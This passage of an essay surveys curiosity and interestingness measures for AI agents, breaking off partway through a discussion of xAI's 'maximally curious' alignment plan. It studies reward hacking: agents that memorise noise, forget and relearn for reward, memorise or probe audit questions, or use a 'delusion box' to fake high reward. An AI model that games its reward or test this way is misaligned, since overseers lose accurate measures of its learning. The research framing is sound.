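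The sceptic has two reasonable replies. The first is that empowerment measures control rather than interest, since it doesn't fade as the agent learns. The second is that empowerment again relies on the log score, because when outcomes are noisy, the mutual information is how much seeing the lamp improves the expected log score of someone guessing which way the agent set the switch. But neither the agent nor anyone else has to make that guess, and when there is no noise, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

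Logical depth, the time that the fastest short program takes to produce some data, is further still from any task. Its definition uses code length to determine which programs count as short, and it needs a reference computer, but it doesn't mention an agent. This limits its use as a measure of interest. An object is equally deep for someone who has never seen it and someone who has studied it all her life, so depth can't explain why one is fascinated and the other is bored.

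### Some task or the assigned task

Task performance means success at a goal fixed independently of the agent's curiosity. The sceptic is right that, for valid measures such as information gain, there is always some decision problem that would give the same numbers. But that problem may not be one anyone has assigned, so the sceptic's conclusion relies on a broader sense of "task".

Frankel and Kamenica's proof constructs a decision problem from the measure of information. In that problem, a forecaster reports her beliefs, and her loss is the amount of information, by that measure, needed to move from her report to the truth. A designer can therefore choose information gain without starting from a task, because a matching task can always be constructed afterwards. Forecasting with a log score, choosing a code that keeps messages short, and gambling with the right collection of bets all give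 the same numbers, so more than one task matches.

Any measure of uncertainty can be derived from some decision problem if it is zero when the agent is certain and never rises on average when the agent receives news, so having such a derivation does little to distinguish a measure. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) first presents these functions as "pure" measures of uncertainty, without reference to why the uncertainty matters, and then shows how to derive them from decisions.

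A useful theory of information can start without decisions. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) sets minimal requirements for a measure of information, the essential one being that it respect Blackwell's ordering. Ginebra doesn't assume that anyone will use the experiment to make a decision, although his measures can be interpreted that way. But many measures meet these requirements, and he accepts that whoever picks one has to decide which aspect of the information she cares about most.

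The sceptic could instead look for the hidden task in the agent's behaviour. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, proves that a finite list of an agent's preferences between signals can identify which actions are worth taking in its decision problem and which beliefs make each one best. A few measurements of how much more the agent values one signal than another then identify its payoffs, except for any part that its actions don't affect. So a hidden task can have observable consequences. For example, if an agent with even odds on the coin prefers the error-prone scanner, it can't be maximising bits.

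However, Whitmeyer's proof assumes that the agent maximises its expected payoff in a decision problem with finitely many worthwhile actions. A forecaster with a log score has infinitely many, one for each belief she might report. More importantly, an agent that values signals only for the bits of information they provide would rank them exactly as that forecaster does, so we can't tell from their choices between signals which of them has a task.

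The argument also confuses performance with improvement. An agent that can already predict a clock perfectly gets a perfect log score from watching it but gains no information. So even if every measure of interest contained a hidden task, an agent could be very good at that task and have no interest in what it observes.

The sceptic is right only in saying that no measure treats all errors neutrally. A designer who rewards an agent for bits of information has, perhaps without noticing, ranked the intermittent scanner above the error-prone one. This choice matters in practice when curiosity is added to a task. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) proves that decision problem A values all information at least as highly as decision problem B if and only if A is equivalent to B plus a separate decision problem. An agent that earns points for guessing and is also rewarded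 for information is therefore in the same position as an agent with two separate decision problems.

Suppose the agent earns one point for a correct guess plus some amount for each bit. It prefers the error-prone scanner if a bit is worth less than about 0.23 points, and the intermittent scanner if a bit is worth more. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* describes the multiplier on a log score in the same way, as the price of a bit. The designer has to choose how many points a bit is worth, because the guessing game doesn't determine it.

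Information gain can therefore be defined without an assigned task, though not without some judgement about which mistakes matter. Other quantities depend on goals more directly. Expected free energy includes the agent's preferences, and Gershman's expected prediction error needs a goal that the agent has chosen. The table sorts the main quantities by what their formulas refer to and shows what the designer, or sometimes the agent, still has to choose.

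| Quantity | What it refers to | What remains to be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Points for correct guesses | An assigned task | The questions and the points |
| Expected free energy, if a game's score sets the preferences | An assigned task and a prediction score | The strength of the preferences |
| Surprisal | A prediction score for the next observation | The predictive model |
| Bayesian surprise and information gain | A prediction score for hypotheses | The hypotheses and their starting probabilities |
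| Learning progress | A prediction score | The loss function |
| Compression progress | A prediction score, plus the model's length | The data to store and the language of the models |
| Expected free energy, if the agent has its own preferences | The agent's own goals and a prediction score | The preferences |
| Expected prediction error | The agent's own goals | The reward for reaching each goal |
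| Flow, as mutual information between means and ends | The agent's own goals, with a prediction score | What counts as a means and an end |
| Suspense and surprise, as movements of belief | None of these | The outcome that the beliefs are about |
| Visit counts | None of these | Which situations count as the same |
| Empowerment | None of these without noise; a prediction score with it | The actions, the sensors and how far ahead to look |
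| Logical depth | None of these | The reference computer and how short a program must be |

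## Whether pursuing them improves task performance

A measure of interestingness can improve an agent's performance on its assigned tasks even if the measure doesn't refer to them. Most engineers who add curiosity to a program hope for this improvement. It isn't obvious why curiosity would help, though, since the agent could pursue a high score directly.

### A reward other than the goal

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which a designer, or evolution, judges its whole life. For a given agent and a given range of environments, the optimal reward r* is the one that leads to the most fitness on average:

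r* = the reward r that maximises E[fitness of a life spent pursuing r]

Here E is the average over the environments and chance events. Fitness is one of the candidates for r, so the optimal reward never does worse than fitness. The open question is whether another reward can do better, and by how much.

In one simulation, a bird lives for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid, with walls that turn the three rows into dead-end corridors. A worm hides at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats.

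The bird plans ahead but doesn't keep track of where it has looked since its last meal. It learns what usually happens on each square, so it expects food wherever it has found food before. Singh and colleagues tested several rewards in 200 such worlds.

| What the bird is rewarded for | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| The best mixture of eating and exploring | 408.7 |

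A bird rewarded only for eating usually gets stuck and does far worse than one that wanders aimlessly. The best mixture of rewards gives exploring a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. The reward for exploring is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. This is 0 for an immediate repeat, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. With the weights applied, an action the bird hadn't taken for ten steps earns it about six times as much reward as eating a worm.

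A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked and knew how worms reappear wouldn't need this help. It could find a worm about every nine steps, or more than 1,000 in a lifetime, by pursuing food alone. Singh and colleagues therefore see making up for an agent's limitations as a major function of intrinsic rewards.

A short life is another such limitation. In a different simulation, an agent lived for 20,000 steps on a grid with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions reduced the penalty for hunger when a box was opening. The agent spent its early life playing with the boxes, so it already knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived. Under some other reward functions, it kept both boxes open more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

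Singh and colleagues use these results to explain why animals are curious. Natural selection favours whatever reward signals lead to the most offspring across many environments, and animals can't work out how everything they do will affect that number. An animal that also enjoys exploring and playing may therefore leave more descendants than one that enjoys only food and sex. This fits the evidence that curiosity is largely innate. Babies explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring is useful, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. On this view, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, because play and sex both predict reproductive success, though sex does so more directly.

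The simulations show only that selection could produce curiosity. Singh and colleagues decided which features the bird's reward could respond to, and they chose the weights by how many worms the bird ate. The exploring term can be defined separately from the task, since its formula doesn't include food, but it is in the best reward only because it helped the bird find food.

### Curious agents in video games

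In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained agents without task reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received reward only for prediction errors, and the researchers used game scores only for evaluation. They also hid the signal that a game had ended. In some games, such as Breakout, an agent can score highly just by trying to stay alive, so that signal would have revealed part of the task.

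The curious agents beat random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on which features of the screen they had to predict. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games they scored about as well as agents trained on the score. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as they disappear. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can easily predict. An agent looking for surprises therefore keeps the ball in play, which also earns points. For similar reasons, a curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the program running the game.

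Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents may do well in games because of how the games were designed. Designers are good at guiding players through a game, so a player who looks for something new usually makes progress as well. If that is right, curiosity should help less in environments that nobody designed for exploration. Even in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. Hugessen and colleagues later found that an agent learned to survive in Tetris by avoiding surprise.

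The case for curiosity is stronger when an agent has a task but is seldom rewarded for it. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time, but this result did not hold once the researchers added a noisy television. In preliminary tests on five Atari games with rare rewards, adding a small curiosity reward improved performance in four. Burda and colleagues expect curiosity to add little in games that give points at every step.

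### Six rewards and three aims

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards in computer-generated worlds in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025). Four were novelty, surprisal, information gain and an estimate of empowerment. The fifth, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards unlikely events and varied actions. The sixth, successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration, rewards an agent for reaching places that are hard to get to from elsewhere.

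In the main comparison, each world had 100 locations, 64 in four rooms and the rest in corridors. Some worlds had a "sink" room that was easy to fall into from elsewhere, a "source" room with shortcuts to other places, or a room where actions had random results. The agents started with no knowledge of their world and explored it for 2,000 steps.

Gruaz and colleagues judged these objectives by three possible aims of curiosity: finding every location, building an accurate model of the world, and visiting all locations equally often. The last aim matters if something valuable could turn up anywhere at any time. An agent that divides its time evenly among 100 locations returns to each one every 100 steps on average. If it spends half its time in a room of 16 locations, it returns to each of the other 84 about every 168 steps.

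To check whether these aims matter for ordinary tasks, the researchers also hid an external reward in each world and measured how quickly the agents reached it. The table shows which of the six did best on average in 135 kinds of world, with 100 examples of each.

| Aim of curiosity | Matching task | Best intrinsic reward for both |
|---|---|---|
| Find every location | Find a reward that is there from the start | Information gain |
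| Build an accurate model | Reach a reward announced after 2,000 steps | Information gain |
| Visit all locations equally often | Find a reward that appears unannounced after 2,000 steps | Novelty |

Results differed greatly between worlds, which the averages don't show. In worlds with a sink, novelty was the best reward for finding every location. Agents seeking surprisal or information gain tended to try every available action, and many of those actions dropped them back into the sink. Novelty was at a disadvantage in worlds with a source room, because an agent can learn all the room's shortcuts only by returning repeatedly, which novelty-seekers avoid.

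The results also depended on the layout of the corridors. Novelty was among the best rewards for finding all 96 locations and for modelling the world when the locations formed a single line beside a small sink, but among the worst when they formed a branching tree, because novelty-seeking agents missed parallel branches. An earlier experiment had found that novelty was the main drive of human exploration, but it used an environment much like the single line. Gruaz and colleagues recommend repeating it with branches.

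Empowerment did poorly throughout. The agents had to estimate it from what they knew, and they initially assumed that an untried action could lead anywhere. Unknown regions therefore seemed to offer no control, and the agents stayed in familiar ones. Once the researchers gave them an accurate map, they spent most of their time in the source room, where they had the most options. The result is evidence against using this estimate of empowerment to guide exploration, but not against empowerment as a measure of control.

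Rewards that seem similar can also lead to different behaviour. When an agent wandered at random in a world that combined every type of room, surprisal and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 over time. But agents that pursued surprisal eventually spent much of their time in the room with random results, while agents that pursued information gain eventually wandered almost at random because they had nothing left to learn.

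A simple average of novelty and information gain came close to the best performance on all three aims in every kind of world. Giving information gain three times the weight of novelty also worked well for finding external rewards. This is the most useful result for a designer who doesn't know what an agent will face. Gruaz and colleagues rescaled each score so that the best of the six rewards got 0 and the worst got 1, so the scores don't show how many steps a better reward saves. Their agents also had perfect memories and could plan with everything they had learned. Singh and colleagues' bird had neither advantage, so the best mixture for an agent with a poor memory may be different.

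### Learning with and without a test

People choosing what to learn also can't know in advance which activities will be worth the effort. Ten and colleagues told 196 of their 382 participants to expect a test on the food preferences of all four monster families. Of these, 45% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 28% of those who could play as they wished. Average final accuracy differed less, at 79% with a test and 76% without. The assigned goal therefore helped overall, although it also led people to waste more time on the random family.

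The researchers then asked how far two quantities could explain each person's choices:

appeal of a family = a × recent accuracy + b × recent progress

Recent accuracy is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with that family. Recent progress is the change in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of those rounds. The weights a and b vary by person and can be negative.

A model that assumes people choose at random among the four families has a log loss of 2 bits per choice. A model using both quantities reduced this to about 1.4 bits, a substantial improvement that still left much of people's choices unexplained. After a penalty for its extra parameter, it did better than models using only one quantity for 71% of people with a test and 74% of those without.

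The test mainly changed the weight on accuracy. That weight averaged 0.26 for people without a test, who tended to choose what they were good at, and −0.23 for people with one, who tended to choose what they were bad at. The weight on progress was about the same in both groups, at 0.08 and 0.06. These averages are close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.64, which suggests that progress attracted some people and put off many others. The experiment is good evidence that people notice their progress, but weaker evidence that they generally seek it.

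Among people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of people who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong. The second figure was lower because many of those people ended up on the random family and stayed there. Among people who didn't master all three, those who expected a test often worked on material that was too hard, while those without a test more often chose material that was too easy.

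Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found a similar pattern in 102 children playing a touchscreen hiding game. The children preferred characters that were newer to them or offered more learning progress, and those more interested in learning progress learned better.

Both findings are correlations, and the causation could be reversed, since quick learners have more progress to follow. In the monster game, progress meant guessing correctly more often, which is also how the researchers judged mastery. Neither experiment tested whether people who pursued progress on one task did better on an unrelated one, which would be a more surprising result.

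### Asking a language model what is interesting

Learning progress can steer an agent away from noise but not from trivial tasks. A robot might improve at stacking three plates, then four, then five, and never run out of slightly different things to learn. *OMNI* (2023) addresses this by combining learning progress with a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting. The language model has learned human ideas of what is interesting from a large body of writing, and further human feedback could refine its judgement. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, applies the approach to environments written as code.

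Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the approach works in practice, but they doubt how far it will generalise, because the language model in effect predicts what a person would want to learn next, and an artificial learner has different abilities and gaps in its knowledge. Current language models also cannot inspect themselves to identify where they could still improve.

This matters for training language models as well as robots. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that naively training a model on its own output leads to "model collapse", so a person or program has to select the output that still contains something to learn. People's sense of what is interesting may be a poor guide for this selection, especially in subjects they haven't explored.

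Better performance with such a judge would also be ambiguous evidence about curiosity. People often write about things because they are useful, so a model that has learned from their writing what they find interesting has probably also learned something about which tasks matter to them.

### Interesting mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test because a program can generate endless definitions and conjectures, nearly all of them dull. Lenat's early program AM used hand-written rules for what counted as interesting. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues had a program learn the rules instead.

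The FERMAT environment starts from a few concepts and builds others step by step. For example, it can turn "y equals x times z" into "x divides y" by requiring only that such a z exists. It can also propose conjectures and send them to an automatic theorem prover. An interestingness measure is a short program that scores each new concept given the theory so far, and the agent uses the scores to decide what to develop next.

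A language model writes many such measures as programs, and the agent tries them out. The system keeps those that lead to the most discoveries and asks the language model to write variations on them. It also periodically extracts useful pieces of the successful programs for later ones to reuse. The resulting measures led to notably more discoveries than hard-coded ones in elementary number theory and finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements.

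Tsoukalas and colleagues count a discovery only if the concept is on a fixed list of well-known ones, so a fruitful concept outside the list gets no reward. They look for the intrinsic reward that brings the most of this extrinsic reward, as Singh and colleagues did with worms. This does improve task performance, but the task is to rediscover mathematics that people already value, and the language model that writes the measures was probably trained on text about much of it. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) has a related aim, to understand what human mathematicians find interesting so that discovery programs can choose their results accordingly. Success would make the programs' results more appealing to mathematicians, but mathematicians can be slow to see why an unfamiliar idea is interesting.

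## How optimising these measures goes wrong

Tsoukalas and colleagues scored their mathematics program against a list of concepts it couldn't change. Most curious agents have no such list and judge their own progress, usually on data they chose themselves, so they may find ways to earn more reward without learning anything useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises it.

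Compression progress looks safe from this problem because an agent seems to earn it only by learning. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, preprint, June 2026) works out when that is true and constructs examples of how it can fail.

### Reward without useful learning

An agent can choose data on which progress is easy. Suppose its reward is learning progress, measured as the fall in log loss on whatever it is watching, and it can record a minute of static and replay it. Its loss on the recording falls from 1 bit per symbol to 0 as it memorises the symbols. It can then record another minute and repeat this forever without learning the hidden rule. Learning progress doesn't count the model's length, so the agent can get as much reward for memorising noise as for learning a real pattern. Compression progress does count it, but has a similar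 problem with pseudorandom data.

The agent may even get worse at what matters. Mittal and Gupta imagine a model with two parts. The first affects only its predictions of the data the agent chooses, and the second affects only its predictions on a separate test. If the agent improves the first part and lets the second decay, it earns reward at every step while its test results get worse.

A curiosity reward can resist noise and still fail to distinguish useful subjects from useless ones. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward an agent for the expected error of its previous model minus the error of its current one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this reward is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information. In a maze with a noisy television, their agent explored more places than agents with older curiosity rewards. But the reward is calculated from whatever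 the agent happens to observe, whether or not it is useful to learn.

An agent can also earn reward by forgetting things and relearning them, if the designer rewards progress but ignores setbacks (called clipping). Suppose an agent knows the hidden rule, so its loss is 0 bits per symbol. It forgets the rule, which raises the loss to 1 bit, and then earns reward for learning it again.

| What the agent does | Loss afterwards (bits) | Signed reward | Clipped reward |
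|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the rule | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Relearns it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Forgets it again | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Relearns it again | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 0 | 2 |

After a thousand rounds of forgetting and relearning, the clipped reward totals 1,000 bits, although the agent knows exactly what it knew at the start. Relearning isn't cumulative progress, though it can still be fun, since someone who has forgotten the ending of a detective story can enjoy it again.

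A designer can stop an agent from choosing its own exam by scoring it on a separate set of questions. If the same questions keep coming up, however, a large enough model can memorise the answers. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test of 24 items, its loss on those items fell by 2.39, while its loss on fresh items rose by 1.50. (These losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

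### The sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta's remedy is a sealed audit, which is a fixed test distribution outside the agent's influence. The agent may train on anything it likes, but its reward depends only on how its loss on the audit changes. If L₀ is that loss at the start and Lₜ is the loss after t steps, then

reward at step t = Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ

The reward is signed, so the agent pays for getting worse. Over T steps, the total is

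(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_T₋₁ − L_T) = L₀ − L_T

When the rewards are summed, every loss between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Suppose the loss goes from 1.0 to 0.7, up to 0.9 and then down to 0.4. The rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.6, the same as the overall improvement from 1.0 to 0.4. If negative rewards were clipped to zero, the total would be 0.8.

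An agent therefore can't keep accumulating reward while its audit loss stays the same or rises. If no model can have a loss below L_min, the agent's total reward can never exceed L₀ − L_min.

A real audit has a finite number of questions, so it measures the true loss only roughly. Let Δ be the largest error that the questions make in scoring any model the agent could reach. The measured loss is at most Δ too high at the start and at most Δ too low at the end, so

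total measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The correction doesn't grow with the number of steps, because only the two ends matter. Its size depends on the number of questions, n, and the number of models the agent could reach, N. If the loss always lies between 0 and R, and the questions are independent random draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R √[ln(2N/δ) / 2n]

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and there are a thousand possible models. With 512 questions, we can be 95% confident that the reward overstates the improvement by at most 0.20. A hundred times as many questions would reduce this limit to 0.02. The number of models matters less, since a million of them would raise the limit only from 0.20 to 0.26. But a large neural network may be able to reach so many models that it can memorise the questions, and then the limit is too loose to guarantee anything.

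An agent can exploit a finite test without seeing the questions. Mittal and Gupta simulated an attacker that had 8,000 attempts at a 200-question test and saw only its scores. Its measured progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24, about twice their estimated 2Δ limit of 1.64. The gap exceeded this limit in all 20 runs. Drawing fresh questions for each score reduced the gap to 1.37, and rounding the scores or releasing only one eliminated it. The attack failed against tests of 3,200 questions or more.

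### Why noise stops paying

Since learning can't reduce log loss below the entropy of the source, the most an agent can earn from a random part of the audit is the initial divergence between its model and the source. If that part is television static in which 0 and 1 are equally likely, an agent that believes 1 appears three times in four can earn 0.21 bits per symbol by correcting its belief, and then nothing more. An agent that already believes the symbols are equally likely earns nothing. If the reward were prediction error instead, both agents would keep earning it from the static forever.

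### Testing the audit on grid puzzles

Mittal and Gupta tested the reward on programs that generate puzzles, in which a model must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. The puzzles came from 24 learnable families and 8 families of pure noise. At each of 5,000 training steps, a scheduler chose which family to train on, favouring those that had brought more reward. The scheduler was the same for every reward. Mittal and Gupta then measured how accurately the model filled in the active cells of grids in a sealed test. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

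| How the families were chosen | Accuracy | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on a sealed audit | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Prediction error on features tied to the agent's actions | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Uniformly at random | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| An oracle that avoids noise | 0.391 | 0% |

The audit reward clearly beat prediction error, which spent half its training on noise. But it beat random choice by only 0.011. Even the oracle, which never trained on noise, beat random choice by only 0.015, so these puzzles left little room for any reward to do better. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge the narrow margin and say that the more robust difference is in how much training went to noise. On that measure, the audit reward did only about three percentage points better than chance, and another reward avoided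 noise more successfully but learned less. The comparison may also favour the audit reward, because it was the only one based on a sealed test and the researchers used a sealed test to judge the results.

In the experiments on failure, when the agent scored itself on its own data, its apparent progress was between 29 and 30, compared with about 0.73 on the sealed audit, so it overstated its progress by a factor of about 40. When the researchers made the agent's data as biased as possible, its audit performance got slightly worse. In the test of clipping, an agent collected 1.42 in reward while its model got worse by 0.07. These experiments used small, artificial problems, and nobody appears to have tried the method on an agent that chooses its own activities in a richer world.

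A limit on the total doesn't stop a reward from distracting an agent either. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a single-author preprint, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a task with a key and a locked door, with an added signed reward for satisfying simulated needs, such as seeing new views and picking things up. The added rewards cancelled in the same way as on a sealed audit, so no agent could earn more than 0.64 from them in an episode. Averaged over training, the agents solved the task 83% of the time. When Metoyer added a free action that satisfied every need at once, the average fell to 14%, below that of agents trained on the task alone. This reward was for satisfying needs, not for curiosity, but the result shows how much depends on the audit being sealed. Mittal and Gupta assume that the agent has no button that changes its score.

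### The price of the guarantee

Two further conclusions seem to follow from the theorem, although Mittal and Gupta don't claim either. One is that the guarantee brings task performance back into the reward, because the audit doesn't depend on the agent's own curiosity. The agent is rewarded for improving on a test that someone else has set, rather than for performing well on it, so an expert whose loss has stopped falling gets no reward.

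Schmidhuber's original reward instead compares two models on the agent's own history, which the agent influences by deciding what to watch, so the proof doesn't apply. A designer could draw the audit's questions from every subject in a library, but would still have to decide how many should be about chemistry and how many about chess.

Interest must also run out eventually under a fixed audit. An agent that starts with a loss of 1 bit per symbol can earn at most 1 bit in total, however long it runs. For the reward to continue, someone has to change the audit, and then the losses no longer cancel. Suppose the audit alternates between two channels with different rules, and the agent's model has room for only one rule. Each time the audit changes, the agent drops the old rule, learns the new one and earns another bit. Even though the reward is signed, its total grows without limit while the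 model never holds more than one rule.

A designer could repair part of this by keeping every old test and adding new ones, so that forgetting always lowers the agent's reward. The agent's total reward would then equal the sum of its improvements on all tests, each measured from when the designer added it. This total could keep growing as long as new tests were added. But someone would have to choose them, and an agent that chose its own could pick tests as pointless as the recordings of static.

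### Agents that want only knowledge

Some researchers have looked for a kind of curiosity that an agent can't cheat, even without an outside test. They study idealised agents, the best known of which is AIXI. It assigns a probability to every computable environment, favouring simpler ones, and plans perfectly to maximise its reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what a reward would lead to if nothing else limited the agent.

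*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces the agent's reward with knowledge. The agent needs no teacher and tries to explore its whole world as well as possible. In a world without randomness, each observation either fits a hypothesis or rules it out, and the agent tries to rule out as much prior probability as it can. If there are 16 equally likely worlds, it prefers an experiment that eliminates eight of them to one whose result would be the same in all 16.

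Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, used a thought experiment to compare this agent with three others. Each agent has a "delusion box", which can replace what it observes with anything it likes:

- An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the highest possible reward. If it would otherwise expect an average of 0.5 out of 1, it starts using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
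- An agent with a goal makes the box display the observations that count as reaching it.
- An agent that seeks correct predictions makes the box show something monotonous, which amounts to building its own dark room.
- An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because seeing what it has told the box to show doesn't rule out any hypotheses about the world outside.

In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would put there. Ring and Orseau offer this as an argument, not a theorem, and it seems to depend on the agent having unlimited computing power. A limited agent could set the delusion box, which controls what it observes, to run long calculations whose results it can't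 foresee. Each result would be new to the agent, even if it was of no use to anyone.

The 2011 agent also fails in worlds with real randomness, because it treats noise as information. In the interview, Orseau said it might stare at a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this agent as entropy-seeking because it looks for observations that are hard to predict. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed a successor that seeks information gain instead.

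Given a choice of two coins, the entropy-seeking agent would toss the one known to be fair, because the result is harder to predict. Its successor would toss the one that may be either fair or two-headed, because it can learn which.

Orseau and colleagues show that the successor doesn't treat noise as information and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids inescapable traps, because it would have little left to learn inside one. As Orseau pointed out in the interview, an agent whose only goal was to predict its future might jump into a trap where every observation was the same, since its predictions would then be perfect. Presumably, though, even an information-seeking agent can avoid only the traps it has reason to suspect.

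### Exploration and irreversible harm

Many proofs about learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and considers agents that explore enough to be sure of eventually doing as well as possible.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its behaviour approaches the best that any agent could achieve from the same position. An agent stuck in a pit therefore counts as optimal if no agent could do better from inside the pit.

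The theorem also assumes that the agent's actual environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because everyday objects give any capable agent the means to destroy itself.

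The proof works because such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has jumped off a ledge ten times, with poor results, and decides never to jump again. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the eleventh jump leads to maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that world too, so it must eventually jump again. The same argument applies after every later jump. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 jumps is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

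The theorem applies to agents that meet a performance guarantee, so it doesn't imply that every curious agent destroys itself. But some agents meet the guarantee through curiosity. One is Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. Inq can gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of exploring falls towards zero. However, it never permanently abandons any option, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that its exploration will leave it destroyed or incapacitated.

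One response is to give up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. In the LessWrong discussion *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Wei Dai asked why designers shouldn't just use an agent that maximises its expected reward given its beliefs, as AIXI does. Such an agent can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. Trying the risky action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action still gives no reward at step 100, the agent becomes 99% sure that it never will. Trying it again would then lower the agent's expected value to less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

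Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its initial beliefs, and that almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of beliefs. The agent may stop at the right point, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Another commenter objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they don't need to try everything. Cohen answered that people are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic uncertainties still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A third participant, summarising the result for the Alignment Newsletter, argued that some exploration can be safe once an agent has a good model of the world. Someone can try an unfamiliar food without knowing whether she will like it, if she is confident it isn't poisonous. This seems right, and it describes most human curiosity, but the agent must still learn what is poisonous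 in some other way.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn from a mentor instead of exploring by itself. When their agent, Mentee, expects to learn a lot by watching, it lets the mentor choose the next action. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor, Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents. The method makes only exploration safe, so Mentee can still destroy itself by taking an action it wrongly believes to be good.

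Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how much help an agent needs. They score an agent by multiplying together its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so even a 99.9% chance per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. They show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help forever or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a setting without such dangers, the agent can ask less and less often and still end up almost as safe as its mentor.

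## Whether an optimiser of interestingness would preserve what people value

An agent that explores without destroying itself may still harm people. If it were powerful enough, their future would depend on whether its objective favoured what they value. Some people think an objective based on interestingness would do so, because people are interesting.

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he wanted to build a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He argued that it would be safe because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. Scott Alexander quotes these remarks and replies to them in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk also objected to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

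Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Developers can make a system maximally curious.
2. The system will find people more interesting than anything else it could do with the same resources.
3. It will learn most about people by letting them live well.
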